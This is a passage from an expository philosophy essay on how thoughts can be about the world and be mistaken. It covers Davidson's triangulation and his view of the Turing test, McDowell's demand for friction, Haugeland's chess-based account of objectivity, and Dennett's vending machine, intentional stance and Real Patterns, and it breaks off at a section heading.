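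But the two lines share more than the cow, since the cow's mother also helped cause both responses. Davidson replies that human beings naturally group cows together, but not the remote causes of cow sightings. That may be so, but a solitary person would presumably group things the same way. Ludwig (2020), in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, asks whether adding a second individual can solve the problem if one individual alone could not have thoughts with content.

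### A brain in a vat

Philosophers often test claims like Davidson's by imagining that a surgeon removes a person's brain, keeps it alive in a vat, and connects its nerves to a computer. The computer sends the signals that the body would have sent, so everything seems normal to the person.

Suppose first that the operation happened last night, and that this morning the owner seems to see a mouse run across her kitchen. She has seen many mice, so her thought is about mice, and it is false. Nearly all her other beliefs about her present surroundings are also false, including her belief that she has hands. She is still right about what mice are like and where she grew up, so perhaps most of her beliefs are true. That won't reassure anyone who wonders whether they have had the operation. Davidson left this possibility open, since he wrote only that such a brain "cannot (for long)" be radically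 deceived about its environment.

A brain that has always been in the vat is a different case, with three possible outcomes, none of which is massive error. No mouse has ever affected this brain. Whenever it thinks what it would express with "There's a mouse", a certain state of the computer has caused the thought. If beliefs are about their usual causes, this one is about the computer state, and it is true whenever that state occurs. If the brain's experiences have no regular causes, then on Davidson's view its thoughts have no content, and it has nothing to be mistaken about. His views on triangulation point to a third possibility, that a brain which has never communicated with anyone has no thoughts at all.

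It isn't quite fair to complain that Davidson has made the beliefs of the brain that was always in the vat true by changing what they are about. Those beliefs never had another subject, and Davidson held that in the basic cases people do not first form a concept and then discover what it applies to. The complaint is better founded for the other brain, if it stays in its vat for thirty years. At some point the computer will have become the usual cause of its "mouse" thoughts. If those thoughts then come to be about the computer, they will also become true. Their owner would have lost her error just by waiting, without learning anything or correcting a mistake, unlike Sellars's necktie seller, who got rid of his by taking the tie outside.

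The argument also lets an ordinary person conclude that most of her beliefs are true, but it seems she cannot tell whether they are about mice or about states of a computer. Davidson would say that she can, because whatever settles the content of her thought about a mouse also settles the content of her thought *that* she is thinking about a mouse, so the two contents always match. McDowell found this kind of reply unsatisfying in *Mind and World* (1994). An interpreter can substitute computer states for mice and reassign all the beliefs to match, while nothing changes in how things seem to the believer. He concluded that such an argument does not show that the believer is in touch with anything in particular.

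### McDowell's demand for friction

McDowell thought the problem lay in the first step of Davidson's argument. If the world only causes beliefs, and only a belief can be a reason for another belief, then the world never gives anyone a reason to think anything. Thinking becomes, in McDowell's phrase, a "frictionless spinning in a void". He compared someone whose belief is merely caused by the world to a banished woman whom a tornado carries back. Nobody can blame her for being there, but being carried there does not give her a right to be there. McDowell thought that without rational constraint from the world, it was hard to see how states of mind could be about the world at all. He therefore thought Davidson was not entitled to assume that people have beliefs and then ask whether those beliefs are true.

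McDowell himself proposed that experience already has conceptual content. When the necktie seller takes the tie outside, he experiences *that the tie is blue*. He can then judge the same thing, and if he is not misled, it is also a fact. The experience is not itself a belief, because back in the shop the tie still looks green to him even though he no longer believes it is green. So McDowell could agree with Sellars that bare sensations justify nothing and still hold that what a person sees can be her reason for a belief.

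Some readers thought this made the world depend on minds. Hornsby (1997), in *Truth*, defends McDowell by separating the act of thinking from what someone thinks. Acts of thinking require thinkers, but what someone thinks, such as that spring has begun, can be the case whether or not anyone thinks it.

Davidson did not accept that experience had to supply reasons. He admitted in 2001 that, in his eagerness to get rid of intermediaries, he had sounded as if he gave experience no role. He explained that someone perceives that it is snowing when falling snow causes her, through her senses and in the right way, to believe that it is snowing. Sensations play some part in this, but they are not evidence for the belief. Simonelli takes this as a reason to read Davidson as a direct realist, for whom people's thoughts reach things in their surroundings with nothing in between.

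Rorty thought McDowell's demand was a mistake. In his view, the world causes some of our beliefs, we justify them to one another, and we answer to no further authority. This makes it hard to say what the detective gains when she finds the bank's records and nobody will listen to her. Rorty can say that the records may help her persuade people later, but it seems she already has a reason to change her mind, even if nobody else ever changes theirs.

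Davidson's reply is better, since the snow at least has to be there for anyone to perceive it. But if a film crew covers a street in convincing artificial snow, a passer-by who believes that it has snowed has the same general presumption in favour of her belief as someone in a real snowfall. Real snow affects what causes the belief and whether it is true, but on Davidson's account it adds nothing to the believer's reasons. McDowell can say that it does, because only the person in the real snowfall sees that it has snowed. He then has to accept that the two have different reasons, even though the passer-by on the film set cannot tell that hers is worse. Philosophers who think that people can always tell what their reasons are will not accept this.

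### Why typed answers are not enough

In "Turing's Test" (1990) Davidson applied his account of interpretation to machines. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 that an interrogator exchange typed messages with a person and a computer and try to tell which was which. He predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator for five minutes, and Davidson thought Turing was probably right. Davidson was interested in whether passing would show that a machine thinks, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* distinguishes from whether a machine can pass.

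Davidson dropped the human competitor, because something might think even though nobody would mistake it for a person. The interrogator now questions a single object, and its answers are grammatical, relevant and well informed. He granted that this could not be an accident and that thought must be responsible for the answers, but it might be the programmer's thought. A programmer who knows what dogs are could give a machine rules that connect the word "dog" only with other words. The interrogator would understand the machine's sentences, since they are in English, but she could not tell whether the machine meant anything by them. To find out, she would have to know how its words are connected with things, and she could not learn that from more verbal answers.

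So Davidson wanted the machine brought into the open, where the interrogator could watch it interact with things she could also see. This is triangulation again, with the machine in place of the child. The machine's body matters, contrary to what Turing assumed, because a machine that could not respond to many of the same features of the world as its interpreter would give her nothing to interpret.

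Even this would not settle the matter, because a machine with a camera might produce "That's a dog" whenever a dog came into range just because its makers had set it up that way last week. Davidson compared it with a man who has never come across a dog but has met many "cogs", which look exactly like dogs but are not dogs. When he first sees a dog and calls it a "dog", he makes a mistake, because his word applies to cogs. Davidson argued that the machine can't mean dog by "dog", since it has never encountered one, and that there is no reason to think it means anything. We can usually assume that people have the right sort of history, but an interrogator has to learn a machine's history from someone or watch the machine long enough to see some of it happen.

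Davidson also thought that a machine would need a great many beliefs to have even one. In a companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", he discussed a computer that can tell a traveller that a flight leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. He argued that the computer does not know this, because it has no idea what a flight is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. Its makers could add those facts, and then the further facts needed to make sense of them. Davidson saw no reason in principle why an artefact could not eventually think.

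Kuczynski, in *Davidson on Turing*, calls the argument against Turing fallacious. He accepts that for some concepts a causal link with the object is part of having the concept, but denies that a thing needs such links to be rational. The concept of a prime number plausibly supports him, since nobody acquires it by encountering one. Davidson could reply that he never required a separate link for every word. He allowed that someone can learn what a guanaco is entirely from books, through words such as "llama", "camel" and "animal", but he held that some of her other words must go back to things she has encountered herself.

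## Haugeland's chess player: how objects can show a judgement to be wrong

In Davidson's account, a teacher can correct a child who calls a horse a cow, but it is less clear what could correct the teacher and everyone else at once. The town that has only ever had electric light raised the same difficulty. If everyone there is wrong about the tie, something besides their training must make them wrong. Haugeland tried to explain what that could be in "Truth and Rule-Following", the longest new essay in his book *Having Thought* (1998).

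Haugeland thought an account of objectivity had a "fatal flaw" if it did not allow everyone to be consistently wrong about something. Jackman, in *Conventionalism, Objectivity and Constitution*, accepts this test and quotes Haugeland's reason for it, which is that if a judgement is objective, someone can make it exactly as her community thinks proper and still get the object wrong.

The essay approaches truth through rules, because making a claim is something a person can get right or wrong. The relevant kind of rule governs what someone does rather than only describing it. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, explains this with an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while an observer follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine and the observer writes "butter", the mistake is in the observer's list. If the man buys margarine when "butter"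 is on his own list, the mistake is in his shopping.

Haugeland asked what rules a person follows when she tells the truth. Like Sellars, he held that people can't follow every rule by interpreting a statement of it, so they must follow some rules in a more basic way. He argued that neither biology nor society was enough to supply these basic rules.

### Butterflies and greetings

Haugeland imagined a species of insect-eating bird that evolved where most yellow butterflies were poisonous and most others were not. The birds have a mechanism that detects yellow butterflies and makes the birds avoid them. A healthy bird, in good light, rejects one of the rare yellow butterflies that are harmless. Haugeland saw no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, because on a biological account the response can only mean "whatever actually elicits it in normal birds in normal conditions",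 and yellow butterflies elicit it. Normal birds set the standard, so a sick bird can fall short of it, but normal birds can't all be consistently wrong.

Toribio thinks that Haugeland gave up on biology too quickly. In her example, an optical illusion makes her see ten steps outside her house when there are twelve, and she falls. She misrepresented the steps even though her eyes and brain were working properly. She argues that the bird is in a similar position. The function of its response is to keep it safe while it feeds, and this time the bird lost a meal although nothing in it had broken down. She calls this "mindless misrepresentation" and contrasts it with the error of Joe, a trained logician. Joe knows that London is larger than Paris and has just learned that Paris is larger than St. Louis, yet he asserts that St. Louis is larger than London. We can ask Joe for his reasons and tell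 him that he should have done better. Toribio agrees with Haugeland that biology has not explained this sort of error.

She is right that something went wrong for the bird. But losing a meal does not establish whether the bird took the butterfly to be poisonous or merely yellow, and only the first would be a mistake about the butterfly. The bird would respond the same way in either case.

Other philosophers took the community as the standard, so that a speaker is wrong when she doesn't speak as her community does. Haugeland agreed that this works for greetings and dance steps. If everyone in a village greets people by touching elbows, that is the right way to do it there. A visitor can get it wrong, but the villagers can't all be wrong, because if they all took up bowing, that would become the right greeting.

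Where swallows spend the winter, by contrast, does not depend on what people agree on. For centuries, many Europeans believed that swallows spent the winter in the mud at the bottom of ponds. Suppose that everyone in the village believes this and laughs at any child who doubts it. Their agreement makes it proper to say that the swallows are in the mud, but the claim is still false because the swallows are in Africa.

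Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, compares Haugeland's argument with Kant's reply to Hume. Hume held that thinking follows laws of nature, and Kant replied that there must also be norms of reason. Haugeland then distinguished two kinds of norm, social propriety and objective correctness. Temple thinks Brandom recognised only propriety, which would mean that anyone who follows all of her community's norms must be right.

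That may be unfair to Brandom. Rouse's *Articulating the World* (2015) quotes a passage in which Brandom wrote that each person distinguishes between applying a concept correctly and merely being taken to do so. A lone villager can therefore say that everyone else is wrong about the swallows. Haugeland would still ask how the swallows themselves, and not just other villagers, could show that she is right.

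### What makes a rook a rook

A rook can be made of wood or ivory, and a bottle cap can replace a lost one. It is a rook because of its role in chess, which depends on what Haugeland called constitutive standards. These differ slightly from the rules that tell players what to do. Temple gives the example of a poker deck whose cards turn over by themselves or say aloud what they are. The rules of poker don't tell players to avoid such cards, but nobody could play poker with them. The constitutive standards of poker require the cards to be opaque and silent and to stay where the players put them.

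A chess player needs two kinds of skill. Her mundane skills let her see where a rook stands, move it, tell a straight line from a diagonal, and notice that her king is in check. Her constitutive skills let her tell whether what she finds meets the standards of chess. Each kind depends on the other. She must see where a rook is to tell whether it has moved as rooks must, and without the standards there would be no rooks for her to see.

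Suppose a rook stands alone on a1, a corner square. It can legally move to 14 of the other 63 squares. The player looks away, and when she looks back, she easily sees that the rook is on b2, one square away diagonally. Haugeland used "conceivable" for anything the players could recognise if it happened, and "possible" for what would also accord with the standards. A rook's move from a1 to b2 is conceivable but not possible. The excluded zone is everything that is conceivable but not possible, and for this one move it contains 49 squares.

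Haugeland required that people be able to recognise anything that occurred in the excluded zone, and that nothing in fact occur there. The first requirement matters because a player who could see a rook only on squares it was allowed to reach would never notice anything wrong, however the pieces moved. A player with ordinary eyesight learns something when she finds every rook where it should be, because she would have noticed if one wasn't.

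The second requirement matters because if rooks kept turning up all over the board, nobody could play chess. Haugeland therefore thought finding a playable game was an achievement that involved learning something about the world. He called it "disclosure" and kept "discovery" for what people find out within a game, such as that they can't defend a rook.

Chess players themselves do much to keep the excluded zone empty. If someone's sleeve has pushed the rook to b2, they put it back. People who study animals or planets can insist on a standard, but they can't make what they study comply with it. This difference is one reason to heed Haugeland's warning that using games as examples is "fraught with philosophical peril".

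Temple uses the two kinds of skill to separate people from other social animals. Chimpanzees in one community in the Congo basin catch termites with a stout stick and a second stick that they make into a brush. The young learn by watching their elders, and Temple thinks this gives them mundane skills governed by social norms. If two such skills prompted a chimpanzee to do different things, it might hesitate or use one of them. On Temple's account, it could not recognise this as a conflict, because it would have no idea that the two results couldn't both be right. This explains what the ability to recognise such conflicts would add to a chimpanzee's skills, but it would take experiments to establish that chimpanzees lack it.

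### The deer that turns out to be a cow

Jackman illustrates Haugeland's account with an animal that looks like a deer from far away and like a cow from nearby. Suppose a walker at dusk sees a deer at the other end of a field. She crosses the field, keeping the animal in sight, and when she reaches it she sees a cow.

Haugeland held that no two findings of mundane skills are incompatible in themselves. We could count both of the walker's judgements as right. She could say that the animal was a deer and then became a cow, much as the necktie seller suggested that electric light changed the colour of ties. Or we could say that by "deer" she means "deer or distant cow", just as Joan's state represented "a cat or a small fox" on the crude causal theory.

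But the walker also holds to the standard, S, that deer do not turn into cows. Let D be her finding at the gate that the animal is a deer, and C₁ her finding close up that it is a cow. D and C₁ are consistent with each other, but D, C₁ and S cannot all be true. This conflict meets Haugeland's definition of a test, which is a confrontation between at least two exercises of mundane skills and at least one exercise of a constitutive skill.

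So far she knows only that she must give something up. Then the animal moos (C₂). The number on its ear tag is in the farmer's register of cows (C₃). The farmer comes over and says that he milked it this morning (C₄). To keep D, she must explain away C₁ through C₄, but if she gives up D, she can keep all four and the standard. Haugeland wrote that in such cases the many findings "gang up on" the one.

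Even if the walker had looked up a hundred times from the gate and seen a deer each time, she should still have trusted her close look, so counting findings is not enough. Her later findings deserve more weight because they come from different skills, which are unlikely to fail for the same reason. She can also explain her mistake by going back to the gate and seeing that other cows look like deer from there in the dusk. To do this she relies on what she knows about distance and light, as the necktie seller had to.

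She could also avoid the conflict by giving up S and deciding that deer do sometimes turn into cows. But if she dropped a standard whenever it caused trouble, no finding would ever count against another. Haugeland wrote that testing becomes "a farce" if people revise their skills casually at the first sign of trouble. The skills have to be resilient, meaning that people keep relying on them despite some conflict. Mundane skills must be resilient too. If one mistake convinced the walker that she could not recognise cows or deer at all, she would have nothing left to test with. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, which draws on Sellars and Haugeland, argues that philosophers often overlook the need for resilience in following rules.

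Haugeland wrote that phenomena "lock arms" to resist the skills, and that the standards make this possible. The standards connect the walker's findings, so a mistake in one will conflict with others. If the animal is a cow, it will also moo, give milk and appear in the register, and anyone who takes it for a deer is likely to come across one of these facts. Greetings can't resist people in this way, because the right way of greeting is just whatever people accept.

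On this account, the walker's judgement is beholden to the animal. It is correct only if the animal is what she takes it to be, and if the animal is a cow, that can make her judgement wrong whatever she or anyone else believes. The view is usually called the beholdenness theory of truth, as in the title of a Wesleyan University thesis, *A critique of John Haugeland's beholdenness theory of truth*.

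### Where the world comes in

All the conflicts in this story are between findings, and a coherence theorist may say that her theory can explain it too. The walker had several beliefs that did not fit together, and she dropped the one that was easiest to give up. The detective investigating the robbery might have done the same and still had a false story about John.

The first difference is in how the walker gets her findings. The standard rules out an animal that is first a deer and then a cow, but it doesn't determine which of the two she will see when she crosses the field. That depends on the animal and on how well she can recognise it.

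The world also affects whether the findings fit together in the long run. Suppose ten people look at an animal in turn, and each reports either a deer or a cow. Of the 1,024 possible sequences of reports, the standard allows only two, all deer or all cow. If the reports were as unrelated to the animal as coin tosses, an allowed sequence would come up once in 512 times on average. In practice, people nearly always agree about an animal they have seen close up, and can usually find out what went wrong when they don't. They can't produce this agreement by insisting on the standard. Haugeland wrote that the balance between mundane and constitutive skills depends only on the objects, which could also upset it.

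The argument resembles BonJour's about long-run coherence, but BonJour started with beliefs and Haugeland started with people applying skills to objects. A novelist can write ten consistent sightings of a cow without applying her skill at recognising cows to anything. A sceptic will ask how Haugeland knows that anyone has ever applied such a skill to an object. His account explains what it is to be wrong about a cow, and is not meant to convince someone who doubts that cows exist.

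Even so, agreement among findings can mislead. Ten people who said "deer" whatever they were looking at would always produce an allowed sequence. Their agreement is evidence about the animal only if they would have reported a cow had one been there. People may also share a source of error. The findings of the townspeople who have only ever seen ties under electric light all agree, and none conflicts with a standard.

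Haugeland's account helps answer whether those townspeople are wrong. Suppose they hold, as Jim did, that a tie keeps its colour when someone carries it through a door. Then they can't be right both that the tie is green in the shop and that it is blue when they see it outside. Which judgement they should give up depends on further findings, such as which dye the maker used. If they have no such standard and expect colours to change with the light, they are not mistaken, and their word "green" does not mean what ours does.

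If the tie never leaves the shop, nobody will make the findings that would conflict. The townspeople's judgement can still be wrong, because what they would find outside depends on the tie, whether or not anyone looks. A conflict among findings lets people discover the error but does not make the judgement wrong.

### Can a standard be false?

Jackman thinks Haugeland was right to combine the two kinds of skill but wrong to treat them so differently. Haugeland wrote that a constitutive finding can show mundane findings to be incompatible with one another, but cannot itself be incompatible with them. In the walker's case, this means that D and C₁ can be wrong but S can't. Jackman compares this with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view that the axioms of geometry define the terms they contain. On such a view, someone who rejects an axiom about lines has started talking about something else,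 rather than discovering that the axiom is false of lines.

Jackman borrows an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined discovering that all cats have always been robots. People have treated being an animal as part of what it is to be a cat. If that is a constitutive standard, then on Haugeland's view the discovery would show that there were never any cats. Jackman thinks we would instead say that cats exist and that we were wrong about what they are. He makes the same point about lilies. When they turned out not to be a natural kind, botanists did not conclude that there were no lilies.

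His other main example is Aristotelian physics. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn wrote that scientists with competing paradigms, or basic frameworks for research, work in different worlds. Haugeland explained this by saying their standards constitute different objects. But Aristotelian physics eventually broke down, so by Haugeland's account its standards disclosed no world at all. Jackman concludes that the Aristotelians would have been talking about an elaborate fantasy while they walked around in the same world as us. The same might be true of us if our physics also breaks down. It is more natural to say that Aristotle's followers and Galileo's could both see a stone fall and were both trying to find out how bodies move, and that the Aristotelians had some false beliefs about it.

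Haugeland also treated rationality as a constitutive standard for beliefs. Jackman objects that if irrational sets of beliefs are impossible in the way that illegal chess moves are, then hardly anyone has beliefs, because almost everyone's beliefs are inconsistent somewhere.

Haugeland thought that standards could be revised. He wrote that constitutive skills are not "immune to repair" and that in empirical inquiry, unlike in games, people may have to repair both kinds of skill. If a conflict persists, they may have to change several skills together, and the result will look like a revolution. But he added that to repair the constitutive skills is "to change the game itself". Jackman replies that scientists are trying to find out what game there is. If so, a change in their standards might correct their understanding of a game they were playing all along.

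Haugeland's remarks answer the charge that standards are mere conventions. An agreement to drive on the left works for as long as people keep to it. But agreeing that deer breed true doesn't make them do so, and if enough deer gave birth to cows, the standard would fail however firmly people insisted on it. Even then, Haugeland could say only that the standard had become unworkable, not that it had been false.

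By Haugeland's own test, an account of objectivity should make sense of everyone being consistently wrong about something. If cats have always been robots, everyone has been consistently wrong about cats. Haugeland's account fails the test because it implies that, in that case, there were no cats to be wrong about. It also makes people wrong about too much, since nobody who said that the cat was on the mat was ever right.

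A defender could reply that "cats are animals" is only a general belief, and that the robot cats would overturn it but leave the more basic constitutive standards for things in place. Haugeland wrote, for example, that we would reject as unreal any supposed things that popped in and out of existence, or that changed according to who was looking at them. But "deer do not turn into cows" seems no more basic than "cats are animals", so the defender needs some way to decide which standards are constitutive. Even very basic standards can be abandoned. Jackman suggests that Einstein may have excluded action at a distance for physical objects, yet a physicist who believed she had found it would still call the objects physical.

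It seems better to accept Jackman's amendment and allow that standards can be false in the same way as findings. The walker should still give up D and keep S, because many people's experience with deer and cows supports S, while only a single glimpse at dusk supports D. Haugeland was right that she could not test anything if she gave up her standards too easily. That is a reason for standards to be resilient, but a resilient standard can still be false.

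### New Year's resolutions

Rouse objects to Haugeland's whole approach, and to Davidson's, McDowell's and Brandom's. He thinks each of them first describes thinking as a separate domain and then tries to show how objects outside it constrain what people think. Each time, critics reply that the account shows only the appearance of constraint. McDowell, for example, accused Davidson of leaving thought spinning in a void. Haugeland's standards bind only people who have committed themselves to them, and Rouse argues that such a commitment has no more authority than "New Year's resolutions".

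A man might resolve to weigh himself every morning and skip dessert whenever he weighs more than 80 kilograms. He chooses the resolution but not what the scales show, and to that extent Haugeland has found a real constraint. But when the scales show 84, the man can still drop the resolution. The walker can drop her standard about deer and cows in the same way.

But a man who gives up his resolution still knows what he weighs, whereas if the walker gives up the standards that connect her findings about animals, she can no longer find out that she was wrong about any of them. On Haugeland's view, she then can't make judgements about animals at all. This gives her a reason to keep some standards if she wants to know about animals, but it doesn't show that she must want to. Haugeland's answer depended on a deeper kind of commitment, which he thought scientists had and computers lacked.

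Rouse starts with organisms living in an environment. He sees no gap between an organism and its surroundings for a theory to bridge, since an organism dies if it stops interacting with them in the right way. He treats language as part of how human beings live in their environment. This puts people in touch with the world, but a way of life can survive a good deal of error. The villagers could believe for centuries, without harm, that swallows winter in the mud. Rouse recognises that success in living is not the only standard, and holds that what people say must also answer to the surroundings they are dealing with. Like Haugeland, he then has to explain how swallows wintering in Africa can make the villagers wrong.

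## Dennett's vending machine: content that depends on interpretation

Haugeland thought people can be wrong about an object only if they hold it to standards. Dennett thought a mistake requires much less. On his view, a vending machine makes a mistake when it accepts a metal slug, at least in the sense that its owners have good reason to call it one. He saw human errors as only a more complicated case of the same thing.

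### A quarter in Panama

In an essay he circulated in draft in 1986, Dennett described an American soft-drink machine with a coin-testing device. When someone inserts a US quarter, the device goes into a state he called Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Some slugs also put the device into Q, and the machine sometimes rejects a genuine quarter. The laws of physics explain all these results equally well, so they give no reason to count any of the results as errors. Accepting a slug is an error because the people who built and own the machine want it to accept quarters.

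Someone then ships the machine to Panama, where the local coin is the quarter-balboa. A coin dealer told Dennett that American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, and that ordinary vending machines can't tell the two apart. Accepting a quarter-balboa would have been an error in the United States, but in Panama it is what the owner wants, and accepting a US quarter is now the error, although nothing inside the machine has changed.

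Dennett thought the point at which accepting a balboa stopped being an error depended on how the machine got to Panama. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it accepts balboas, its first acceptance of one is correct, even if nobody has reset its counter after ten years of quarters. If it went there by mistake, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones are correct once somebody notices how useful it is and puts it to work. Dennett thought no deeper fact about the machine could settle the doubtful cases.

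Once the owner has decided what the machine is for, whether the machine is right still depends on what is put into it, and the owner can't change whether a slug is a balboa. But if a new owner gives the machine a new purpose, what was an error can become a success. Something similar seemed to happen to the brain that spent thirty years in a vat, whose thoughts about mice became true when they came to be about the computer.

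### Who designed us?

Dennett's opponents agreed with him about the vending machine. When he first brought one up in a discussion, the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the example irrelevant because he thought machines, unlike people, have only derived intentionality.

Dennett replied with a story about a robot. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. You can't count on your descendants to look after the capsule, so you build a robot around it that can find energy, avoid danger and make deals with other robots carrying other sleepers. You can't foresee everything it will meet, so it has to make its own plans, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon you. Fodor would have to say that the robot's intentionality is derived, meaning that its states mean something only because of your purposes. Dennett argued that our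 intentionality must then be derived too, because we are, in the biologist Richard Dawkins's description of all living things, survival machines for our genes.

Dennett admitted that it is odd to say our thoughts get their meaning from genes and natural selection, which have no purposes. He answered that selection can still favour a design for one of its effects and not another. Hearts became common because they pump blood, not because they make a rhythmic sound, so a heart that doesn't pump has failed. But nobody specified what each organ or brain state was for, so Dennett concluded that when two accounts of a state's function have equally good support, neither is the true one.

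Dennett's example was a brain circuit, common to fish and people, that responds to patterns with a vertical axis of symmetry. Before there were churches and bridges, the main things in nature that looked like this were animals facing the viewer, so the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that the circuit signals, roughly, that someone is looking at you. On this account, a harmless symmetrical object that sets off the circuit causes a false alarm, which it would not do if the circuit signaled only symmetry. Dennett preferred Braitenberg's account because it explains why animals have the circuit. Similar reasoning gives some support to Toribio's view that Haugeland's bird made a mistake when it rejected the harmless butterfly.

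Realists reply that there is a fact about what a person believes, whether or not any interpreter could find it. In Dennett's version of a standard example, Jones travels to a planet that has no horses but does have "schmorses", which only a trained biologist can tell from horses. Realists say that when Jones looks at a schmorse, he either falsely believes it is a horse or truly believes it is a schmorse, unless the journey has left him with no definite belief. They say this doesn't depend on how we choose to describe him. Saul Kripke, discussing Wittgenstein's remarks on rules, voiced a natural reason for thinking so: a person who adds two numbers seems to know directly, without having to form a hypothesis, that she means addition.

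Fred Dretske thought that learning could supply the missing fact. In his view, a newly built robot would have only the functions its engineers assigned to it, but its states could acquire meanings of their own as it learned from its surroundings. Fodor objected that nothing marks the point where practice ends and real errors begin. Dennett added that if learning can give a state its meaning during one lifetime, natural selection should be able to give an inborn state its meaning over many lifetimes.

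These are good objections to Dretske, but they don't answer Kripke. Dennett accepted the consequence that people have no special authority about what their thoughts mean. He may not have needed to, since he could have borrowed Davidson's point that whatever settles what a person means by "plus" also settles what she thinks she means by it. Her confidence would then be justified even if her meaning depends on interpretation as much as the vending machine's does.

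Dennett's best case for indeterminacy was an imaginary tribe with a word, "glug", for an explosive gas in their marshes. All the glug they have encountered is methane. A visitor shows them acetylene, a related gas, and they call it glug. Nothing in their past behaviour shows whether "glug" means methane or any gas of that family, and it is hard to believe that a hidden fact settles it. They could still make many errors, such as calling steam "glug", which would be wrong on either interpretation.

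The appeal to evolution is less convincing. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, points out that people attributed thoughts to one another and to animals for centuries before anyone had a theory of evolution. He thinks an animal's beliefs depend on how it behaves and would behave in various surroundings, not on how it came to be that way. He agrees with Dennett that if nothing could settle which of two things an animal believes, there is no fact about which one it believes. So someone can accept the lesson of the vending machine without treating natural selection as our designer.

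### Three ways to predict what something will do

If content depends on interpretation, there has to be a difference between good and bad interpretations. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) looked for that difference in prediction. He described three predictive strategies, which he called stances.

From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of nature, as a cook does when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, we assume that a thing will do what its makers or natural selection designed it to do. Almost anyone can tell from an alarm clock's dial when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails if the clock breaks or someone fills it with liquid helium, and then we have to return to the physical stance.

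From the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been able to find out, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. A chess player uses this stance when she expects the computer to leave her knight alone because it would lose a rook by taking it.

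The method starts by attributing true beliefs, much as Davidson's interpreter does, and requires a special explanation for false ones. If a man in a bar believes that there is a snake on the next stool, we explain his belief by saying that he seems to see one there, and that he knows where he is and what a stool is.

Dennett held that anything whose behaviour this strategy reliably predicts, over a wide range, is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". On his view, choosing to see something as a believer doesn't make it one. He compared the strategy with astrology, which people also use to predict behaviour. Astrology doesn't work, so there are no "astrological systems".

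Many things have beliefs by this test. Dennett mentioned clams, which stay shut until they are convinced the danger has passed, and a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it comes to believe the room is warm enough. The thermostat is a limiting case because so little determines what its belief is about. As Frankish (2024) explains in *What are large language models doing?*, Dennett warned against attributing beliefs about rooms and boilers to it, because it can't distinguish these from other things. At most, it believes that something is too something. The same device could regulate the water in a tank if it were attached to a float and a valve.

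Bennett thinks that thermostats don't have beliefs, and that Dennett could have excluded them by adopting a "unity condition". Under this condition, we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if doing so unites episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles towards its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. The chemical and the movement fully explain what happens, so it adds nothing to say that the creature wants food. Another animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different sights and smells. These episodes have in common only that the animal does something likely to get it food in surroundings like those. The thermostat resembles the tentacled creature, since it always makes the same response to the same input.

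This condition improves on Dennett's test because it gives the world a definite part in fixing content. We have to mention food to describe what the second animal does, because no smell or patch of colour could replace food in the description. The condition also applies to creatures without language. Bennett holds that a monkey giving a leopard call wants the others to believe that a leopard is near, and not only to climb a tree, if it calls in situations where they could use the information in different ways. Davidson would still deny that the monkey has beliefs, but he would need to explain what is wrong with this evidence.

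### Nine hundred dots

Some critics complained that Dennett had made beliefs into useful fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he replied that a belief is real in the way a pattern is real, and he offered a way to measure this. His example was a rectangle of ten rows of ninety dots. Each row starts with ten black dots and alternates between ten black and ten white, which produces five black bars. He printed the rectangle six times with different amounts of random noise.

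Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. If the receiver already knows the pattern of bars, the sender needs to send only the corrections. Suppose the noise changes each dot with probability p. With the most efficient code, a changed dot costs −log₂ p bits on average and an unchanged dot costs −log₂(1 − p), so the corrections for the whole picture take about

900 × [−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

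At 1% noise, about 9 dots have changed and 891 have not. Each changed dot takes 6.64 bits to encode and each unchanged dot takes 0.0145 bits, for a total of about 73 bits. The last column of the table shows how much the sender saves by using the pattern.

| Noise | Dots changed, on average | Bits for the corrections | Bits saved out of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
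| 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

At 50% noise, knowing the bars doesn't help, because each dot is as likely to be wrong as right. Noise also makes ordinary image files harder to compress. Geometry Matters reproduces six of Tyler Millhouse's pictures of a checkerboard, each 65 kilobytes before compression. The clean one shrinks to 1 kilobyte, and the noisiest doesn't shrink at all.

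Dennett counted a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". He suggested describing a picture by stating the pattern and then listing the exceptions by number. But picking out one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so at 10% noise a list of 90 exceptions would be as long as the original. Someone who knew only this method would find no saving. A better code saves 478 bits, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

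So whether a pattern allows a shorter description, and by how much, is objective, but the interpreter chooses which pattern to use. Suppose a picture matches the bars with 25% noise and also matches a more complicated design with only 10% noise. Describing it as bars plus corrections takes 730 bits. The complicated design takes 308 bits to describe and its corrections take 422, which also adds up to 730. Both patterns are real by Dennett's test, but different dots count as noise under each. A person who cares only about the general look of the picture may also leave out the corrections and say "bars, with 25% noise".

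Beliefs work similarly on this view. A man says that dogs are harmless but crosses the road whenever he sees one. His sister thinks he believes that dogs are dangerous and is ashamed to admit it. His wife thinks he believes what he says and crosses the road from habit. Each can predict most but not all of what he does. If one predicted much better than the other, that would be a fact about the man. If they do equally well however long they watch him, Dennett would say there is no further fact about which of them is right.

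### Snow and bubble gum

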